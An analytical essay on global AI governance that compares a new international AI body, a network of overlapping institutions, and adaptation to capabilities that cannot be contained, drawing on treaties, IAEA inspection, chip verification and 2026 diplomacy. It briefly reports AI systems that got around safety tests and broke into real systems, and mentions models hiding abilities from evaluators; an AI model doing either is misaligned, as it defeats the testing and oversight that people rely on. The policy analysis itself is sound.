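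Singh and Reuel conclude that state and corporate power at times reinforce each other. Their cases show that this happens, but with only one case for each possibility, they cannot show how often. They do not measure power, and they acknowledge that Meta may have been only a channel for Russia's campaign. They also note that a state that gains power from a company's surveillance tools may later be unable to manage without them, which is another example of the governor's dilemma.

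When both sides gain, neither has much reason to restrain the other. Chesterman observes that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but almost no leverage to do so, and that the companies, which do have the leverage, have no interest in limiting their own profits.

Other countries have the same difficulty. Bremmer reports that foreign governments are increasingly reluctant to crack down on American technology companies for fear of how Washington will react. The Trump administration has already imposed retaliatory tariffs over taxes and regulations that affect these companies. A government that wants to regulate an American AI developer may therefore have to bargain with both the developer and the United States.

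## The view that a new international body is needed

A government that cannot restrain an American AI developer by itself may have more success working with others. Leaders of small and middle-sized countries have led the push for an international AI body. They want it to address two problems that national governments struggle to solve alone.

The first reason for a new body is that rules in one country can push work to another. Chesterman warns that a government that regulates AI too early may drive developers to more permissive countries. He cites the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after Christian lobbyists secured a moratorium in 2001. Developers would gain nothing by moving if every country had the same rules, but countries are far from that. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important international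 AI initiatives, and that a hundred countries had joined none.

The second problem is distrust. Suppose the United States and China would both prefer that neither trained models above a certain size. Each would still gain by training one secretly while the other stopped. Each knows this about the other, so both would still fear cheating after promising to stop, though inspections might remove that fear.

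Neither problem strictly requires an international body. Countries can agree on common standards without inspectors, and rivals can inspect each other directly. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, an arrangement that lasted 13 years. An international body would add a referee independent of both rivals and give other countries a say.

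### What leaders asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
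- UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The third request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. The call does not specify the capability levels or who would measure them, and a body that can only convene states cannot stop a company from training a model.

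Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. By mid-October the signatories came from more than 30 countries, most of them European, according to Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026). Komaitis considers the testing requirements essential but doubts the need for a new institution. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI oversight* (2026) notes that the United States and China are both missing. Companies in those two countries build most frontier models. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch either. The Netherlands, home of the chip-printing machine maker ASML, did.

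In Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, blames American priorities and describes President Trump as caring only about beating China. The same article reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. His idea is close to the stability board that Bremmer and Suleyman suggested in 2023.

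Britain is trying to use the G20, a group of large economies that already includes the United States and China. It will chair the group in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to adopt the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) lists the compact's main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 has no inspectors and works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text.

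Timing is another difficulty. Burnham has warned that AI is near a "tipping point", but G20 leaders will not meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Meanwhile, Britain is putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the agreement fails, Britain will have lost a year in which it could have regulated the companies on its own territory.

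### A treaty with limits and penalties

Proposals for what a binding agreement might contain have come from outside government. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that thinks superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until scientists know how to proceed safely.

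The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²³ that improve an existing model. Developers would need approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and that training would be monitored. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

Owners would have to declare any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could reach 10²² in less than three weeks.

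Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites. If a country persisted in dangerous development, whether or not it had joined the treaty, members could go beyond economic sanctions and sabotage its systems or use military force against its hardware. That threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power would risk the kind of disaster the treaty is supposed to prevent.

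The limits would also become less effective over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what had once taken 8 × 10²⁴. MIRI therefore wants to ban some research as well, but monitoring chips would not detect researchers working out a better training method on a whiteboard. MIRI concedes that new methods could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

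### What nuclear inspectors do, and whether AI inspectors could do it

Supporters of a new body often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Since the 1970s, its inspectors have checked whether countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting uranium or plutonium to make them.

The process starts when a country gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material and the designs of the facilities that handle it. For AI, governments would declare data centres and the chips inside them, after getting this information from the companies. But a country can leave things out of its declaration. Iraq declared its civilian nuclear sites while running a secret weapons programme, and inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accepted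 it. Because so few factories make advanced chips, AI inspectors would have the extra check of comparing countries' declarations with the factories' sales records.

Inspectors next use material accounting. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is left at the end. The result should be zero apart from measurement error, which can be large. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so at a plant that handles eight tonnes a year, an error of 1 per cent could hide the loss of ten bombs' worth.

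Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, because they are whole objects with serial numbers. But counting doesn't work for AI models, because someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so no shortfall appears in the accounts. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip count whether the owner is training a medical model or one that finds weaknesses in power grids.

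The inspectors then visit to check seals and cameras, take measurements and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. A swab can reveal enrichment that the operator never declared. A finished training run leaves no such residue, and an operator who controls the logs can delete them.

Getting access for inspectors would be even harder. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to begin with those two countries, so the missile inspections of the 1980s are a closer precedent than the IAEA. Private ownership is less of an obstacle, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit commercial plants.

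As a last step, if the IAEA's board of 35 countries finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Referral did not stop North Korea. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's plutonium figures did not match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the board referred it to the Council in 1993. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors had detected the problem. If AI breaches were referred to the Council in the same way, the United States and China could each veto any action against itself.

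### Watching chips and data centres

Verification would be most reliable for the largest projects. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a city and needs heavy cooling equipment, so satellites and power records can help other countries find it. Those countries would need the owner's cooperation to find out what the chips are doing.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect hidden training runs. While a model trains, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in its memory. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training, including the data and settings. The inspectors would pick some fingerprints, rerun the matching parts of the training and check whether they got the same result. A mismatch, or a fingerprint that the record did not explain, would suggest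 a hidden run. Inspectors would also have to track chip sales, because they can only check chips they know about.

The owner has reason to resist, because training data and methods are trade secrets. A Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to send them to an office staffed mainly by American experts. Inspectors might instead rerun the work on computers inside a secure site that both countries had checked. But each country would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment, and a country that distrusts American chips would not want to rely on a monitor built into them.

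Baker and colleagues (2025) look for ways around this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six layers of checks, which are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

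A treaty signed now could start with declarations, chip sales records and visits to large sites. These measures would expose a huge undeclared data centre, but they would give much weaker evidence about what a declared data centre was training. They would also miss most uses of open-weight models, which can run on a few chips anywhere.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China began talking about AI in earnest in September 2026, but they did not discuss inspections. They held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides also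 agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

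An incident channel is useful if a runaway cyberattack looks deliberate, since a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel depends on the country with the problem choosing to report it. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

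Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to both "any military decisions" and a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might violate an agreement on the former but comply with one limited to the latter. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side has made public any means of verifying it.

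Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

The two governments also disagree about who should be involved. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that, after the September summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. China gives up little by taking that position while the United States opposes new controls, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would admit inspectors.

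### Whether a catastrophe has to come first

Chesterman doubts that governments will build a strong institution before something terrible happens. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the UN, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the IAEA. When UN members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, he found no willingness to attempt anything ambitious and no money for it. Even talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower danger, have gone on for more than a decade.

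The nuclear case is less encouraging than his list suggests, because even a catastrophe was not enough to secure agreement on international control. In 1946, less than a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for its full inspections, took effect in 1970.

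Chesterman's counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chemists had warned about these chemicals in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol two years later, without waiting for mass deaths. The 2026 diplomacy has a similar trigger. The Finland–Norway call cites AI systems that got around safety tests and broke into real-world systems.

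The ozone negotiators had advantages, though. Like AI negotiators, they were dealing with a few large producers, but the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide the next war has no substitute to switch to. Scientists also agreed much more about the ozone layer than they do about AI, where Chesterman sees no consensus.

The protocol's trade rules may be easier to copy. Members stopped trading the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could likewise sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspection. For that to work, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands would all have to take part, and the United States would have to accept inspectors in its own data centres.

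## The view that a network of overlapping institutions is enough

Some scholars doubt that governments will create a strong world body for AI, but think governments can manage without one. They believe many institutions can oversee AI together if each does a limited job and shares what it learns.

### Polycentric governance and regime complexes

The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. In the 1970s reformers considered the many small police forces around American cities wasteful and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues compared forces that served similar neighbourhoods and found no large department that consistently did better than the small ones. The best size depended on the task, though, and a few large providers worked better for some services, such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

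Polycentric governance is government by many independent centres of decision that adjust to one another, with none in charge of the rest. In notes on a book chapter about AI, Kohalyk reports that Ostrom's followers in the Bloomington School also require a single system of rules, enforced by either institutions or culture. Police forces around an American city mostly had one, because they worked under the same state laws and courts, but governments have no similar system for AI.

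In international relations, a regime complex is a set of institutions with overlapping mandates and no hierarchy among them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) borrows a definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 study of the rules on plant genetic resources. The term does not imply that the arrangement works.

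Cihon and colleagues thought a central body would be more efficient and carry more political weight. A well-designed one might also prevent forum shopping, in which a government or company takes its case to whichever institution suits it best. But they thought a central body could also be slow and brittle, and would struggle to attract members if its rules were strict.

Matthijs Maas, one of the three, later came down in favour of many institutions. His book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) starts from the fact that AI is arriving in a world already full of rules on trade, aviation, telecommunications and human rights. An AI pilot for cargo planes, for example, would fall under aviation rules and perhaps cybersecurity rules as well. The two sets might conflict, reinforce each other or leave a gap. As Rayón-Viña (2026) explains in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas’ Book, Architectures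 of Global AI Governance*, Maas wants policymakers to stop looking for the best single institution and follow five steps:

1. Examine where a new regime comes from and whether it is politically viable.
2. Map the institutions that already exist.
3. Track whether they are fragmenting or integrating.
4. Assess how effective and legitimate the results are.
5. Design ways to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent.

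Maas thinks that a system of many institutions adapts faster because they can try different answers, and that a lobby that captures one has not captured the rest. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he adds that a regime can be effective without being a comprehensive worldwide treaty.

Chesterman accepts that loose commitments can develop into something more substantial. Human rights law, for example, began with commitments that many states joined because they demanded little. But he objects to the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in Maas's book, because states and companies may have no common purpose. The five steps could help a willing ministry coordinate with its neighbours, but they give a company that profits from a gap in the rules no reason to help close it.

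### The internet as a model

Advocates of a network often point to the internet, which works worldwide without a central governing body. When one route fails, traffic takes another. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call attempts to centralise AI governance premature. They expect AI governance to be resilient in the same way as the internet, with other forums carrying on when one stalls. Some forums will duplicate each other's work, but Kerry and colleagues regard the duplication as a set of natural experiments.

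Their main example is a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 adopted in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. The code drew on voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from companies. Another 49 governments then joined a group supporting the code, without needing a treaty. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed a way for companies to report whether they were following it.

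The code's later history is less encouraging. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the Hiroshima Process. The OECD's work could continue without the leaders' attention, as the network argument predicts, but it was still collecting voluntary reports about a voluntary code. Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which a stronger regulator would oversee.

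Komaitis, responding to the Finland–Norway call, draws a more specific lesson from the internet, whose institutions have narrow jobs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks and devices, and ICANN coordinates names and other identifiers.

Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, an American centre opened to coordinate responses, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own teams, and in 1990 some of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to exchange information. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to work like this. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a language problem that a Silicon Valley tester missed, and shared methods would let evaluators in London check the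 finding.

Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which changes what happens to those who refuse to cooperate. A network operator that ignores the common standards loses its connection to everyone else, but a developer that refuses to let an outside laboratory test its model can still sell it unless a government or a large customer objects. Komaitis calls for accredited evaluators and controlled access to models, but a network of evaluators cannot compel a company to provide that access.

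ICANN's history also complicates the comparison. Kerry and colleagues write that the US government largely left ICANN alone before giving up its role entirely. But Washington had an early veto over ICANN, so internet governance developed with a powerful state behind it.

AI institutions also have not divided the work as clearly. A 2025 survey of more than a hundred of them by Johannes Geith and colleagues found that they have no hierarchy among them, are concentrated in Europe and differ little in what they do, according to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026).

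### What national AI strategies can show

A network may be forming without much formal diplomacy if governments are already learning from one another. Singh, Dua and Shehu (2026), in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, looked for signs of this in the national AI strategies of 53 countries and in policy documents from the EU and six UN-affiliated organisations. They grouped the documents into 60 sets, one for each country or organisation.

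Singh and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. The method assumes that every document mixes topics in some proportion. If 70 per cent of a strategy belongs to a development topic in which "farmers" makes up 2 per cent of the words, and the word never occurs in the strategy's other topics, then "farmers" should make up 1.4 per cent of the strategy. The algorithm works backwards from the actual words to the topics and proportions that would best explain them. Because the results depend on settings the researchers choose, they ran thousands of models and merged similar topics until 18 remained.

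Several groups of countries shared a topic:

- Spain and Turkey shared one with Argentina, Brazil, Chile and other Latin American countries.
- Most EU members shared one with the EU itself. It also appeared in the strategies of Britain, Singapore and India.
- The World Bank shared one with developing countries such as Egypt and Uganda.

The United States, China and Canada each had a topic to themselves, and Japan shared its main topic only with South Korea. Apart from the World Bank's, the UN organisations' documents had little in common with national strategies. Singh and colleagues conclude that some powers lead in AI, but that other countries do not simply follow them. In Project Syndicate's *AI’s Shadow Global Governance* (2026), Singh goes further and suggests that "something like global cooperation is already taking place".

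The study cannot support that last step, because similar documents can have other causes. The EU asked its members in 2019 to write AI strategies, so part of the European cluster reflects that request. The Latin American cluster may partly reflect vocabulary, since Spanish-language plans often organise their aims around *ejes*, or axes. Two countries with the same shortage of engineers could also write similar plans without consulting each other.

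Even deliberate copying is different from cooperation, because a government can copy a paragraph on incident reporting and never send anyone a report. Countries with very different strategies may also cooperate. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, although neither country's strategy shares a topic with any other country's. Better evidence of cooperation would be a test result that one country passed to another, or a product that a company changed because of a foreign evaluator's finding.

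*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) has the same difficulty. It examines 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, and two groups of Asian and Pacific countries, ASEAN and APEC. All four forums had the same ten priorities but used different methods. To reduce bias, for example, APEC used supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union promised more representative data. Turobov and colleagues conclude that "the accountability outcomes converge". But the documents record what the forums intended, so they cannot show whether any bank stopped using a biased lending model.

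### Which tasks a network can do

Some problems need every country's cooperation and others need very little. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods on this basis. A global public good benefits people in every country, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, explains three of Barrett's types:

- A single best effort needs only one capable country. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe.
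- An aggregate effort depends on the sum of what countries do. Monaco can stay out of a climate agreement without much effect, but the Kyoto Protocol bound only 38 wealthy countries and gave more than 150 others a reason to leave the work to them.
- A weakest-link good needs every country. Polio can return from the last place that fails to eliminate it.

Barrett also has chapters on coordination, where countries need a common standard, and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from doing something. AI Impacts (2016) gives an example of mutual restraint, nuclear non-proliferation, which is difficult because many countries have strong reasons to want a deterrent.

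Progress in safety research depends mostly on the single best effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding an ability and publishes the method, evaluators everywhere can use it. A network suits this work because many teams can try different methods and only one has to succeed. But a company may keep a useful method secret, and each developer still has to apply what researchers discover.

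Incident reporting is closer to an aggregate effort. If a hospital in Nairobi reports that a model recommended a dangerous dose, a hospital in Oslo can check its own system. The other reports are still useful if one small country doesn't contribute, but a large developer that doesn't report could hide thousands of cases. The reports also have to use compatible definitions. Tanner and colleagues note that California and New York have coordinated their definitions, and that the OECD has a common system for classifying incidents. A network can spread such definitions, but a company that reports its own failure faces embarrassment and legal risk, while its competitors learn from the report without facing either. Some companies will therefore report only if a law requires it.

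Containing dangerous capabilities is a weakest-link problem. Suppose three companies build models that can find serious flaws in banking software. Two guard their models' weights, but the third publishes its own. Criminals can then use the third model, so the first two companies' restraint has given the banks some extra time at most. Containment also requires all the companies to hold back, though each could win customers by releasing its model while the others wait.

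Containment depends only on the countries and companies that can build or steal such a model at the time. It is easier than eradicating polio while few can do so, and becomes harder as costs fall. A network can help a member that lacks skill, for example by teaching a small developer how to protect its weights. It can do little about a member that is capable but unwilling, because members choose their own commitments. Imposing a penalty on that member, such as cutting off its chips, would take a powerful state or a binding treaty. Kerry and colleagues concede a similar point about military AI, where they think no broad consensus on limits is possible until the United States and China agree.

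### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has recently added two institutions to the network. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members selected from more than 2,600 candidates (UN, 2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

One finding was that computing power is concentrated, with the United States holding about 75 per cent of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves others to decide what to do. Outsiders also know little about how AI companies manage risk internally, beyond what the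 companies publish.

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year term.

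A seat in Geneva is a real gain for the hundred countries that the UN counted in 2024 as outside all the main AI initiatives. How much their absence from those initiatives matters depends on the task. Countries without advanced developers have no frontier models to leak, so leaving them out does little immediate harm to containment. It does more harm to incident reporting, because their hospitals and public offices will run into problems that testers elsewhere did not anticipate. It also gives them less reason to accept rules that richer countries wrote without them.

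### Institutes, summits and rival clubs

The national AI institutes are the closest thing to the expert teams that Komaitis wants. Britain and the United States created theirs around the time of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. A network announced in November 2024 links them with others, including the institutes of Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore and the EU's AI Office. China is not a member and has its own network of universities and research institutes.

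The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 an executive order set up a separate voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the institute's parent agency only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two arrangements would connect, so even within one government, overlap had not produced a clear division of labour.

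Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared who may join 15 AI institutions and agreements. They gave the network of institutes the lowest score, 0.25 on a scale from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal membership). Western-led bodies tended to admit countries that shared their values and to concentrate on rights and safety. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would admit any state and concentrate on development. Guey and colleagues scored it from its stated plans and found that it still lacked a budget and voting rules.

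Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the Chinese organisation in July 2026. None was Western and few were African, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. A month earlier, ten new partners had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip and mineral supplies, bringing it to 24 signatories. Some participants worried that the two groups would divide AI governance into rival camps. These camps would still form a regime complex, but they would be further from having the shared rules that Ostrom's followers require.

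The focus of the AI summits has changed from host to host. China and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley declaration, but China did not sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul. Chesterman reports that the 2025 Paris meeting replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and that many attendees compared it to a trade show. India, the next host, emphasised AI's impact and the sharing of its benefits.

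Kerry and colleagues' argument from redundancy is strongest when forums fail for separate reasons, as when one host loses interest and another takes over, and weaker when the same rivalry holds back several forums at once. Participants in the July 2026 discussion expected little from that autumn's UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

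## The view that AI capability cannot be contained, so societies must adapt

Some researchers conclude that governments can delay but not prevent the spread of a capability, because one developer's release can undo everyone else's restraint. They say governments should use the delay to prepare.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falling training costs to chips that perform more calculations per dollar each year and better algorithms that need fewer calculations to reach the same result. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

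Pilz and colleagues' model has two steps. A developer spends i dollars to buy h(i) calculations, and an AI model trained with that many calculations reaches performance a(h(i)). Over time, h and a both improve, so each dollar buys more calculations and the same number of calculations produces better performance. A given level of performance therefore costs less to reach, and more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. The same spending also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

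If a large AI company, a mid-sized business and a hobbyist each had a fixed budget, the company would be the first to train a model that can find serious flaws in banking software. Some years later the business could afford to train one, and eventually so could the hobbyist. By then the company's budget would buy a far more capable model. In practice, the largest developers have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else and kept their best methods secret, which widens their lead.

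The performance effect helps defenders somewhat. Dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of a few large developers, who can warn others and may be able to use their stronger models for defence. This advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve while everyone else catches up.

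### How fast the cost falls

Suppose a capability costs C dollars to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs C/k^t. If C is $100 million, the reported upper bound on GPT-4's cost, and k is 3, the cost falls to about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

Published estimates of k differ widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The table applies these values to the $100 million capability.

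| Yearly fall (k) | Cost after two years | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $6.3 million | 6.6 years |
| 3 | $11 million | $1.2 million | 4.2 years |
| 10 | $1 million | $10,000 | 2 years |
| 50 | $40,000 | $16 | 1.2 years |

Ho's figures don't account for chips getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run gain in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Including this gain would raise k from 10 to 15 and lower the four-year cost to about $2,000.

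The $16 in the last row shows how much the results depend on the assumed annual rate, which nobody knows well; it is not a serious forecast. Developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses estimates of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times a year, which are lower than Ho's and close to the table's second row. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a fall of several times a year is likely.

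Small developers may also gain less than the average suggests. Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including the outputs of stronger models, which someone else must build first. Some methods save more computing in larger training runs. In one experiment he discusses, a modern design needed 6.3 times less computing than an older one in a small training run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger.

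Using a published model is a quicker way to gain a capability than training one from scratch. If a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, everyone else pays only to run it, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. The table therefore shows how long a capability might stay expensive if nobody publishes the weights of a model that has it.

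### The unilateralist's curse

Risk rises with the number of capable actors, even if nearly all of them are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take some action alone. Each member wants what is best for everyone but estimates the action's value with some random error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

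Suppose n actors can each take a harmful action, and each independently has a probability p of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, the risk is 4.9 per cent with five actors and 63 per cent with a hundred. To keep the risk at 4.9 per cent with a hundred actors, each would have to cut their chance of error to 0.05 per cent.

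The true error rate may be higher than 1 per cent. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, an actor's typical error in estimating the harm is about as large as the harm itself. A single actor then has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

The historical cases cited for this view include the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was preventing public scrutiny of nuclear policy. A developer might publish a dangerous model's weights for similarly public-spirited reasons.

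The formula assumes that the actors' judgements are independent, but AI developers read the same research and may use the same safety tests. If a hundred developers all relied on one test with a 1 per cent chance of error, the risk of a harmful release would stay at 1 per cent. If they relied on five independent tests, with twenty developers using each, it would be 4.9 per cent. Correlation makes it less likely that any developer releases a harmful system, but when a shared test fails, all the developers who use it make the same mistake.

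People who consult several AI advisers may get no warning when all of them are wrong, because none of them disagrees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong on about one question in twenty million. When the simulation gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen were wrong on about one question in 66.

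Unlike correlation, a shared bias towards optimism raises p for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, notes that such a bias could lead even a single actor to go ahead. The formula leaves out criminals and armed groups, who intend the harm and also gain access as costs fall.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that well-meaning actors pool their information, hold a vote, or go ahead only if the benefits look well above zero. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year produced guidelines. Such coordination is much harder for hundreds of developers in rival countries, who may not even know of one another. Deferring to the group also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably have stopped Daniel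 Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going.

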